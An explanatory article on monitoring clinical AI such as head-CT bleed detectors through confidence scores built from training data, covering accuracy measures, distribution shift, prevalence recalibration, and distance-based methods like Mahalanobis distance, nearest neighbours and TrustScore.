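# Monitoring clinical AI with confidence methods built on its training data

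## What it means to monitor a clinical AI through its training data

Clinical AI is software that takes a patient's data, most often a medical image, and returns a prediction for a clinician to use. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. Every clinical AI model makes mistakes, and its output seldom shows which predictions are wrong. A monitor is a second method or program that estimates how far to trust the output of the first, called the primary model.

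Many monitors give each prediction a confidence score, which should be lower when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. Some compute this score from the primary model's training data. A model learns from examples, so it should do best on patients who resemble them. Because those examples come with known answers, developers can also count how often the model was right on the ones most similar to a new patient.

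### One head CT from scan to output

A head CT is a stack of X-ray slices through the skull. Bleeding inside the skull is an emergency, and several companies sell models that detect it. The inner workings of these products are mostly secret, but Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built their own bleed detectors and published how they did it in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*.

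The researchers began with 18,370 head CTs from a public collection used in a 2019 Radiological Society of North America competition. About 41% showed a bleed. During training, a network predicts the label for each scan, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual label and adjusts the network's weights (the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the error. Training stopped after 100 passes through the data. The training distribution consists of the population the scans came from and the process used to record them.

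Software then turns a new patient's scan to a standard orientation, rescales it to 0.45 mm per pixel and crops or pads each slice to 512 by 512 pixels. The network takes 30 neighbouring slices at a time and converts them, layer by layer, into more compact lists of numbers. The list in one of the last layers, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long, is the embedding. Scans that the network processes in a similar way have embeddings that lie close together, so many monitors work on embeddings instead of pixels.

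The final layer reduces the embedding to two raw values, *a* for "bleed" and *b* for "no bleed". The softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax score for "bleed" = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

With *a* = 2.0 and *b* = 0.5, the score is 0.82. The formula doesn't guarantee that 82% of scans with this score contain a bleed, even though the score looks like a probability. A network is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies in this way, and it can rank scans well without being calibrated.

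A whole scan has more than 30 slices, so the researchers slid the window along the stack and averaged the scores. Averaging can hide a small bleed. If the bleed raises the score to 0.8 in one window while three other windows stay at 0.1, the average is 0.275. That is below a decision threshold of 0.5, so the result is "no bleed".

The maker chooses the threshold, and raising it reduces false alarms but misses more bleeds. The 2023 clearance summary for Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, which the FDA published and Innolitics reposts, gives results at several thresholds for a model trained on over 200,000 brain CTs. On thin-slice scans, at a threshold of about 0.060, the model found 91.4% of acute subdural and epidural bleeds and wrongly marked 13.3% of negative scans. At 0.136, it found 86.5% and wrongly marked 3.1%.

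Little of this reaches the radiologist. The Annalise product sends a notification that moves the scan up the reading list. The FDA-cleared detector in the 2025 study by Fang and colleagues returns yes or no and marks suspicious slices, and its maker discloses neither the training data nor the architecture. Some products also give a probability score. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026), from a hospital in Seoul, covers three bleed detectors that do and one that gives only yes or no.

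### Counting right and wrong answers

The usual accuracy measures all come from four counts. The counts below are from *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024), which covers 14 months of head CTs that radiologists read remotely for the US Department of Veterans Affairs while one commercial detector ran alongside. Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) state in the study's data sheet, *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)*, that they used the radiologist's report as the correct answer and left out 3,383 scans on which the AI returned an error.

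| | Radiologist reported a bleed | Radiologist reported no bleed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI output "bleed" | 1,192 | 4,464 |
| AI output "no bleed" | 384 | 52,281 |

Sensitivity is the share of real bleeds that the model finds: 1,192 of 1,576, or 75.6%. Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it passes as clear: 52,281 of 56,745, or 92.1%. Prevalence is the share of all scans that contain a bleed, here 2.7%. Positive predictive value is the share of "bleed" outputs that are right: 1,192 of 5,656, or 21.1%. So about four alarms in five were false, from a model with an overall accuracy of 91.7%. (A program that answered "no bleed" every time would have scored 97.3%.)

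Positive predictive value changes with prevalence even if the model stays the same. Fang and colleagues counted bleeds in 6.5% of emergency scans and 34.8% of in-patient scans at their own institution. A detector with the sensitivity and specificity in the table would have a positive predictive value of about 40% on the emergency scans and 84% on the in-patient scans.

All these figures are for one threshold, whereas AUROC covers every threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen scan with a bleed gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Seoul comparison, the products that supply a score reached 0.96 to 0.99 on 436 of the initial 615 scans. The researchers had removed follow-up scans, scans with heavy motion or metal artefacts, and a few other difficult groups.

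The same measures apply to a monitor, except that the "positive" case is now a wrong prediction by the primary model. These measures can make a worthless monitor look good. The detector in the table made 4,848 errors, of which 4,464 were false alarms. A monitor that flagged every "bleed" output would catch 92% of all errors, and 79% of its flags would be correct, but it would catch none of the 384 missed bleeds.

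### Why hospitals want a score for each case

Hospitals seldom check whether their AI's predictions were right. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe. Ten were not monitoring their AI at all, mostly because their projects were still in early validation. Most of the answers therefore described how radiologists had evaluated a model before routine use. The most common method was to compare past radiology reports with the AI's output by hand, and radiologists usually complained that they lacked the time and resources.

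Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, say that manual checking takes prohibitive time and expertise. A commercial AI bleed detector had processed their 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals, and they reviewed 1,726 (6%) of the radiology reports by hand. Of those, 236 (14%) were too ambiguous or incomplete to settle whether there was a bleed. That rate is probably higher than the rate across all reports, because the reviewers had concentrated on scans where the AI and the report seemed to disagree. Still, for some patients the report cannot provide a correct answer to check the AI against. The reports are also not independent evidence, because the radiologists could see the AI's result while they dictated.

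When an answer does come, it comes late. Mohammad Ghasemi-Rad and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, say such delays make the usual feedback-based checks impractical in healthcare. An audit next month can't help a radiologist decide whether the alarm on the screen now is the one in five that is real. In the Veterans Affairs study, scans with a false alarm took 9 minutes 40 seconds to read on average, against 8 minutes 38 seconds for bleed-free scans without an alarm. Some of that extra minute may reflect harder scans rather than the alarm, but a score that separated true alarms from false ones would clearly be useful.

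Tracking a model over many patients is a different job from judging one prediction. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic tracks 17 in-house imaging algorithms, which run more than 10,000 times a week in total. Staff plot weekly counts on control charts, which mark the range of ordinary variation, and compare scanner settings and patient demographics with limits taken from the development data. One week the count for an algorithm that maps nerve tracts fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the images and the routing software no longer sent them on. A confidence score for each prediction could not have revealed this, because there were no predictions to score. Control charts can also miss errors in individual predictions, since a model can maintain its accuracy all year and still be wrong about the next patient.

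### Which methods count as training-data-based

A training-data-based method looks up the training cases, summarises them or fits something to them. Held-out cases, which come from the same source but that the developers kept out of training, count too. A monitor might look up the ten training scans whose embeddings lie nearest to the new one. It might store only the average and spread of all the training embeddings and use them to measure how far away the new scan's embedding lies. Or it might use held-out cases to find how often a softmax score of 0.8 went with a correct answer, and adjust the score to match.

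Distance methods are mostly used for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means deciding whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes it as finding images so far from that distribution that the model probably cannot handle them well. A hospital usually wants failure detection, which means deciding whether the prediction is wrong, whatever the cause. The two overlap, but how much they do has to be measured.

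Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, falls outside the definition because it requires no training cases. Dropout is a training technique that disables a random subset of a network's units at each step. The Monte Carlo version keeps dropout active after training, runs the same scan through the network many times and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. This requires access to the network's internals.

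Deep ensembles are harder to classify. Developers train several networks of the same design from different random starting points, and confidence is low where their predictions diverge. González and colleagues consider this a simple and reliable strategy. Building the ensemble requires the training data, or something very like it, but ensembles still fall outside the methods built on training data because the score comes from disagreement among networks and the monitor never compares the patient with past cases.

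A hospital can compare the AI's output with radiology reports even if the product is closed, because the comparison doesn't require access to the training data or the model's internals. Flanders and colleagues automated the comparison by having nine large language models extract the diagnosis from each report. The detector's apparent quality depended on which language models were used. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.52 with GPT-4o alone and 0.57 with a majority vote of all nine. The language models also often misclassified scalp swelling as bleeding inside the skull. Better language models may fix such errors, but the comparison would still have to wait until a radiologist has read the scan and written the report.

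### Who can run such a monitor, and whether it works

In their policy brief of May 2026, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that monitors built on a model's own training data, and deep ensembles, "can be effective in research settings". But they object that nearly all these techniques need access to training datasets, model weights or intermediate outputs, which vendors of commercial products typically don't provide. The brief gives no figures for the research successes, and Fang and colleagues are promoting their own alternative, a set of five separately trained models that check a closed product from outside. Still, their objection about access clearly holds for the detector in their 2025 study, because a hospital that receives only yes or no from a model with undisclosed training data cannot compute a distance to that data.

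That claim is about who can run a method, and it doesn't settle whether the method works. The Mayo Clinic developed its 17 algorithms in-house, so vendor secrecy would not prevent it from running a distance score on all of them. The score could still fail to pick out the algorithms' errors.

Inferring that a monitor built on the training data will flag this model's mistakes in this hospital because it scored well in research requires five premises. Only the fourth is about access.

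1. The training data are informative about the patients this hospital sees. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, and it can be as plain as bleeds in 41% of the training scans and 2.7% of the scans in use.
2. The score measures unfamiliarity or doubt. It might instead follow something incidental, such as slice thickness. A score taken from the network's own output has a further problem, because deep-learning models tend to be overconfident, as González and colleagues point out.
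3. A poor score marks a likely error of the kind this hospital meets. A model can be right about a scan from an unfamiliar machine. It can also be wrong about a scan that looks ordinary: for each product in the Seoul comparison, the median missed bleed was less than a twentieth of the size of the median detected one, and a scan with a tiny bleed may closely resemble the normal scans in the training set.
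4. The hospital can obtain what the method needs, whether that is the training cases, a summary of them, the embeddings or just the softmax score.
5. Flags improve decisions. Radiologists read these scans with or without the AI, so a flag helps only when it leads one of them to catch an error that would otherwise have got through, and only if the false flags do not cost more than that is worth.

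## How patients in use differ from the training data

A monitor built on training data can help only if those data are informative about the patients a hospital sees now. Let x be everything the primary model receives about a patient, such as a head CT, and y the correct answer, such as "bleed". The training distribution is then a joint distribution, p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of input and correct answer. A distribution shift is any change in p(x, y).

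The training set is only a sample from that distribution. If one patient in 10,000 has a metal plate in the skull, a random sample of 18,370 scans has about a 16% chance of containing no such patient.

A product's intended use describes the patients its maker wants to serve, who may not resemble the patients in the training data. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested commercial software that scores mammograms for signs of cancer. According to an executive of its maker, iCAD, the software was trained on about 6 million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The company has published no detailed description of these images. The Swiss screening programme in the study also used a Philips machine, and the software accepted its images.

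### Changes in inputs, prevalence and correct answers

The joint distribution can be split in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and p(x | y) describes the inputs seen in sick or healthy patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses these factors to define covariate, prevalence and concept shift.

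In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. The hospital sees a different mix of inputs, but the probability of disease for a given input is the same. A new scanner is the standard example. Blum and colleagues ran the iCAD program on 22,673 mammograms from 2022 and 2023. With one threshold for all machines, it flagged 23.5% of the Siemens mammograms and 5.0% of the Philips ones. It caught 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but 65.7% on the Philips machine. The Philips figure is based on only 35 cancers, so its 95% confidence interval is wide (48% to 81%). Radiologists had found 94.3% of the same cancers, so most were visible on the images. A separate threshold for the Philips machine raised the program's detection rate there to 77.1%, still well below the rate on the other machines.

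This may not be pure covariate shift, though. If the Philips machine renders tumours more faintly, the same grey patch could mean cancer on a Philips image and no cancer on a Siemens one, and then p(y | x) has changed too.

In prevalence shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. For example, when a bleed detector is moved from an emergency unit to an outpatient clinic, fewer of the patients have bleeds. This is prevalence shift only if the bleeds look the same in both places, which is doubtful in practice because people with large fresh bleeds seldom go to an outpatient clinic.

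In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input can have a different correct answer, as happens when the definition of a disease is revised. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has several definitions in current use. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a sepsis model from the records company Epic as a silent trial on 198,494 hospital encounters. The research definition, Sepsis-3, gave 5,832 cases, a public-health surveillance definition gave 3,881, and one based on a Medicare quality measure gave 2,366. The model's scores were the same in all three comparisons, but its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.85 under the surveillance definition and 0.94 under the Medicare-based one. The hospitals had trained the model on Sepsis-3, yet it ranked patients best under the Medicare-based definition.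 At every threshold, however, a smaller share of its alarms was correct under that definition than under Sepsis-3.

### An 80% prediction at two prevalences

Take a bleed detector that is calibrated on a training set containing 41% bleeds. An outpatient clinic where 5% of scans show a bleed starts to use it, and it gives one scan a score of 0.80. If bleeds and healthy brains look the same in both places, the true probability follows from the odds, which are p / (1 − p):

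- Odds for a score of 0.80: 0.80 / 0.20 = 4
- Odds of a bleed in the training set: 0.41 / 0.59 = 0.695
- Likelihood ratio: 4 / 0.695 = 5.76
- Odds of a bleed in the clinic: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526
- New odds for this scan: 5.76 × 0.0526 = 0.303
- New probability: 0.303 / 1.303 = 0.23

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such a scan is among patients with a bleed than among patients without one. It depends only on p(x | y), so a pure prevalence shift does not change it. The "80%" prediction is now right about 23% of the time, and the score has to reach about 0.93 before a bleed is more likely than not.

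Temperature scaling, a popular way of recalibrating a network, cannot make this correction. It divides the network's raw values, *a* for "bleed" and *b* for "no bleed", by a single positive number. A score of 0.80 means *a* − *b* is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by any positive number leaves it positive, so the score stays above 50%. Lowering the score to 23% requires subtracting 2.58 from *a* − *b*.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested calibration on 30 medical image classification tasks. They started from balanced classes and shifted the mix until the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest. Calibration error generally grew with the shift, and temperature scaling alone did not prevent it. Adding a constant for each class and weighting the cases by the expected prevalence kept the error close to zero. This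 requires an estimate of the new prevalence but no labelled cases from the new hospital. However, the researchers created the shifts by resampling the same image collections, which keeps the distribution of images within each class, p(x | y), fixed. That may not hold in a real hospital.

*A real-world demonstration of machine learning generalizability* (Salehinejad, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) shows how far a real case can depart from the calculation. The team trained a bleed detector on 21,784 head CTs from the Radiological Society of North America collection. Its positive predictive value was 96.5% on the collection's own test set, where prevalence was 35.2%, but 66.3% on all 5,965 non-contrast head CTs from the team's emergency department in 2019, where prevalence was 11.3%.

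If only the prevalence had changed, positive predictive value would have been about 86%. The rest of the fall came from drops in sensitivity (from 98.8% to 91.3%) and specificity (from 98.0% to 94.1%). At a fixed threshold, a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect sensitivity or specificity, so either the scans within each group looked different or the two datasets established the correct answers differently. Adjusting for prevalence doesn't correct for either of these differences.

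### Patients and images missing from training

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs that can occur under it. Reweighting and recalibration both assume that new patients fall within the support of the training distribution. If an input falls outside it, the training data provide no basis for estimating p(y | x).

A new disease is the clearest case. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of COVID-19 pneumonia appearing after a model has learned about bacterial pneumonia. If the model's only outputs are "bacterial pneumonia" and "healthy", its softmax scores for a COVID-19 patient still add up to 1 across those two, and one of them may be high. (The article files new diseases under concept shift, so the terms vary between papers.)

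Most gaps are harder to see, because a finite training set cannot show whether a kind of patient missing from it was impossible or merely rare. *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026) found that predictions about intensive-care patients and fall risk were worse for out-of-distribution patients. Detection methods caught the obvious cases but were less reliable on subtle shifts.

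Inputs can also change even when the patients and the machine stay the same. Mammography AI usually works on images that the machine's software has already sharpened and adjusted for human readers, and manufacturers update that software. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such upgrade tripled the share of women a commercial AI would have recalled for further tests. Resetting the AI's threshold lowered the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. With a separate threshold for each software version, the AI would have recalled 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, so the upgrade had mainly shifted the scores and not destroyed the information in the images.

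Such differences are common. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected settings from 498 machines in the United Kingdom. They found seven machine models, each running between two and seven versions of the acquisition software. One centre appeared to have custom image processing. The researchers also point out that an upgrade can multiply an AI's recalls even when the change in the images is hardly visible.

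### Why a monitor without local labels needs an assumption

Two hospitals could have patients with identical records but define sepsis differently, one by Sepsis-3 and the other by the Medicare-based definition. If both run the same primary model and the same monitor, the monitor will produce the same output at each hospital because its inputs are the same. It may use the training data, the model's weights and every new patient's record, but it receives no correct answers from either hospital.

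In the counts from Dutta and colleagues, the two definitions disagree on at least 3,466 of the 198,494 encounters (5,832 minus 2,366). For each of these, any yes-or-no prediction is right in one hospital and wrong in the other. If the monitor flags the prediction, it raises a false alarm in the hospital where the prediction is right, and if it doesn't, it misses the error in the other hospital. Across the two hospitals, the monitor must therefore make at least 3,466 mistakes, however well it is designed.

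Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general result about estimating a model's accuracy. Suppose someone knows the training distribution p(x, y) and the new hospital's p(x) perfectly. Without further assumptions, they can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy there only if this knowledge leaves just one possible p(y | x) for that hospital. Collecting data from more unlabelled patients does not help, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of p(x) but cannot show which of the possible p(y | x) is the true one (*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, 2026).

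Assumptions avoid this problem by ruling out some of the possible labellings of the new cases. Under covariate shift within the training support, p(y | x) stays the same. Under prevalence shift, p(x | y) stays the same, so the new prevalence can be worked out from the new mix of inputs. Some methods that fit confidence to labelled cases assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new case among the reference cases would not change their joint probability.

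A hospital still has to know which assumption holds, and the same unlabelled data can fit more than one. Suppose half of the training scans show a bleed, and a bright patch appears on 80% of scans with a bleed and 10% of those without. The model predicts a bleed whenever a scan has a patch. At a new hospital, 17% of scans have a patch, down from 45% in training. A test for drift would detect this drop but not identify its cause.

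| | If the shift is covariate shift | If the shift is prevalence shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scans with a patch | 17% | 17% |
| Scans with a bleed | 30% | 10% |
| "Bleed" outputs that are right | 89% | 47% |

The argument shows that a monitor's success depends on the kind of shift, not that monitors fail in practice. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) describes a monitor that worked on Mexican COVID-19 data. The researchers measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and set a cut-off at the 95th percentile for each training period. Cases above the cut-off contained most of the prediction errors, and performance on the remaining cases hardly varied over time. In those data, uncertainty evidently kept tracking error as the epidemic changed. Another hospital would need some of its own labelled cases to check that the same holds there.

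### Measured losses over time and between sites

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. The table gives AUROC and calibration slope at validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

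| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| 30-day outcome from CT or MRI | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

In the ward and sepsis systems, calibration worsened within months while AUROC barely changed. Changes in patient demographics explained little of this. Calibration loss was more closely associated with missing inputs, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran. These associations come from four anonymised systems from one organisation, so they cannot show how common such losses are elsewhere.

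Other studies also find that calibration degrades more easily than ranking. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulates different retraining schedules on real records. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, was 0.031 with weekly retraining and 0.052 with none. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model kept an AUROC of nearly 0.90 on patients from elsewhere, but only 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted.

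Performance declines less for some models. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examines an intensive-care registry in Silesia from 2010 to 2020. After adjustment, the association with death differed significantly between periods for 15 of 37 risk factors. Yet a model built on earlier patients still ranked later patients well by risk, and its calibration slope stayed near 1. It overestimated risk in the final period, but a single correction to the baseline risk could fix this. Dutta and colleagues found no drift, though they checked for it over less than six months.

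A threshold set on older data can become unsuitable for new patients even when the model still ranks cases well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of Google's mammography AI at 12 London sites in 2023, with a threshold based on data from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rate was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers had to reset the threshold, although AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new data.

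Differences between sites can be just as large. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the Epic sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own patients. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The score threshold needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another.

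A monitor that flags every prediction with a confidence score below a fixed cut-off can have the same problem, because its cut-off also comes from past data. It might still rank predictions well but flag far too many or far too few of them.

### What makes training data representative

Developers often deliberately train on a different case mix from the hospital's. A network learns more about bleeds from a training set with 41% bleeds than from one with 3%, and the odds calculation can correct for the difference afterwards. A training set that matches the overall mix can still have too few cases in some groups. Salehinejad and colleagues used a collection from several institutions and countries, but only 354 of its 21,784 training scans showed an epidural bleed, which lies between the skull and the brain's outer lining. In their emergency department, the model identified 7 of 25 epidural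 bleeds as epidural, though it could still flag such a scan under another type of bleed.

An AI's performance in small groups is also hard to check. The retrospective part of Kelly and colleagues' study included 115,973 women, of whom 1,132 were of mixed ethnicity. At the study's average cancer rate, about 20 of those 1,132 would have cancer. The AI's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points below to no difference. A monitor that looks up similar past cases also has little evidence for these women.

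The labels themselves can also be wrong. If the radiologists who labelled the data tended to overlook tiny bleeds, the network learns to call such scans clear, and the held-out labels contain the same error. A monitor fitted to the held-out cases will then give high confidence to these mistakes. Salehinejad and colleagues had three neuroradiologists review every scan on which their model and the radiology report disagreed. This corrects many labels, but it cannot find a bleed that both the model and the report missed.

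Shortcuts are features that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Kopanitsa describes a pneumonia detector, studied by Zech and colleagues, that had learned to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. It did well in internal tests but much worse at other hospitals. A shortcut can also mislead a distance-based monitor, since the embedding may place two patients close together because they went to the same hospital, even when their lungs have little in common.

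Even a training set without these faults goes out of date. Mackenzie and colleagues note that a mammogram should ideally count as normal only after the next screening visit confirms it, which in the UK is three years later. By the time the labels are complete, some of the mammography machines will be running different software.

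## Measuring how far a patient lies from the training data

A distance-based monitor passes a new scan through the primary model, takes the embedding from one of its layers and measures how far that embedding lies from those of the training scans. This distance can be defined in several ways, and each requires the hospital or the vendor to store different data.

### Distance to the class averages

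The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from an average, in units of the data's spread. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) applied it to neural networks.

For a bleed detector, the developers first run every training scan through the network. They average the embeddings within each class, which gives one mean for "bleed" and one for "no bleed". They also compute a covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embedding varies within a class and how the numbers vary together. Both classes share this matrix. For a new scan with embedding z, the squared distance to class c is:

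D_c² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the class mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. If the numbers in the embedding vary independently, the formula reduces to squaring each number's difference from the class mean, dividing by that number's variance and adding up the results. A difference therefore counts for more in a direction where the training scans hardly vary. The score is the distance to the nearer class.

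Lee and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs, and used photographs of house numbers as the foreign images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs, the softmax score rejected 32% of the house numbers and the plain distance rejected 55%. Changing each input slightly before measuring, and using a weighted sum of distances from several layers, raised the distance method's rejection rate to 96%.

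### Distance to the nearest training cases

The Mahalanobis distance suits data in which each class forms a single oval cloud, but embeddings often don't have this shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues ran a statistical test on their embeddings in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) and found that the classes were not normally distributed.

Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It rescales every training embedding to length 1 and stores it. For a new case it does the same rescaling, computes the straight-line distance to every stored embedding, sorts the distances and takes the k-th smallest:

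r_k = ‖z − z_(k)‖

With k = 50, a single odd training scan cannot make a new scan look familiar. Sun and colleagues used this value for a training set of 50,000 photographs.

The nearest-neighbour distance did better on average than the Mahalanobis distance, but the result depended on which foreign images were used. Both scores came from the same network, with the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar photographs. The Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 9% of house numbers and 84% of photographs of places, while the nearest-neighbour distance wrongly accepted 28% and 48%.

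### Density around the patient

Ramalho and Miranda (2019), in *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, estimate how densely the training cases surround a new one. They find its k nearest neighbours among the training embeddings and add up the distances:

S = Σ d(z, z_j), over the k nearest training cases j

A large sum means that few training cases lie nearby. A second version adds up only the distances to neighbours whose label matches the primary model's prediction. A third counts the neighbours with matching labels instead of adding up distances.

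Ramalho and Miranda then train a small second network to predict whether the primary model is wrong. Its inputs are the neighbours' embeddings, whether each neighbour's label matches the primary model's prediction, and the softmax score. The second network learns from the primary model's mistakes, which can come from held-out cases or the training cases. If the primary model makes no mistakes on its training cases, the mistakes must come from held-out cases.

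### TrustScore

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare two distances:

TrustScore = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

If the model predicts "bleed" and the nearest "no bleed" training scan is three times as far away as the nearest "bleed" scan, the score is 3. A score below 1 means the training case nearest to the patient has a different label from the prediction. Before measuring distances, the method can discard the fraction of each class that lies in its sparsest regions, because these cases may be outliers or mislabeled.

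Jiang and colleagues point out that the distances can be computed from any representation, including the raw inputs, and not only from the primary model's. Someone with labelled cases could therefore compute a TrustScore for a model that outputs only its prediction. But the score's quality depends on the representation. It beat the models' own confidence on five benchmark datasets with few variables, but gave little or no improvement on images, and the result on photographs in 100 classes was essentially negative.

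Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under some assumptions about the data, a high enough TrustScore means the model probably agrees with the best possible classifier for those inputs. That classifier can still be wrong. If a scan with a tiny bleed looks the same as a normal scan, the best guess is "no bleed", and a model that makes this guess can get a high TrustScore and miss the bleed.

The table shows what each method would need for a bleed detector with 18,370 training scans, if each scan had one embedding of 512 numbers.

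| Score | What it stores | What it computes for each patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance | Two class means and a covariance matrix, about 263,000 numbers | One distance per class |
| k-th nearest neighbour | All the embeddings, about 9.4 million numbers | A search through the embeddings |
| Density | All the embeddings and their labels, plus the second network if there is one | A search, then a sum, a count or a run of the second network |
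| TrustScore | The embeddings that remain after filtering, and their labels | One search per class |

These methods are not demanding for a modern computer. Ramalho and Miranda kept embeddings for 1.2 million photographs in 5 GB of memory. However, the covariance matrix can be slow to estimate because its size grows with the square of the embedding's length. In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) needed about 70 seconds to estimate it for embeddings of 10,000 numbers and almost two hours for 20,000, using 1,000 samples each time. Measuring a new sample's distance then took a fraction of a second.

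### Unfamiliar patients and ambiguous patients

Suppose a bleed detector's embedding has only two numbers. The mean of the "no bleed" scans is (0, 0) and the mean of the "bleed" scans is (4, 0). In both classes, the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.25. A new scan has the embedding (0, 2). Its squared distance to "no bleed" is 0²/1 + 2²/0.25 = 16, so the distance is 4. Its squared distance to "bleed" is 4²/1 + 2²/0.25 = 32, so the distance is about 5.7.

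If the classes are equally common and normally distributed, the odds of "no bleed" depend only on the difference between the squared distances:

odds = e^((32 − 16) / 2) = e^8 ≈ 2,981

The probability of "no bleed" is therefore 99.97%, yet only about one "no bleed" scan in 3,000 lies at least this far from its class mean. A scan at (2, 0), by contrast, lies at an ordinary distance of 2 from both means, since about one scan in seven lies at least that far from its own class mean. But the odds are e^0 = 1, so each class has a probability of 50%.

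| Embedding | Distance to "no bleed" | Distance to "bleed" | Probability of "no bleed" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 2) | 4.0 | 5.7 | 99.97% |
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| (0, 20) | 40.0 | 40.2 | 99.97% |

Unfamiliarity is different from ambiguity. The second number in the embedding adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it cancels when the classifier compares them. A scan at (0, 20), which resembles nothing in the training data, therefore gets the same probability as one at (0, 2). Lee and colleagues note that a Gaussian classifier with a shared covariance matrix has the same mathematical form as a softmax classifier, so a softmax score can also fail to reflect how unfamiliar a scan is.

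Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, ignored the class labels and measured the distance to the average of all the training data. This detected foreign images about as well as the class-based version, which suggests that in real networks the distance does not depend on how confidently the network can classify an image.

A low TrustScore doesn't show whether a patient lies between the classes or far from both. If the class means stand in for the nearest training cases, the scan at (2, 0) has a score of 1 because it lies halfway between the classes. The scan at (0, 20) also has a score of about 1, because both classes are so far away that the difference between their distances hardly matters.

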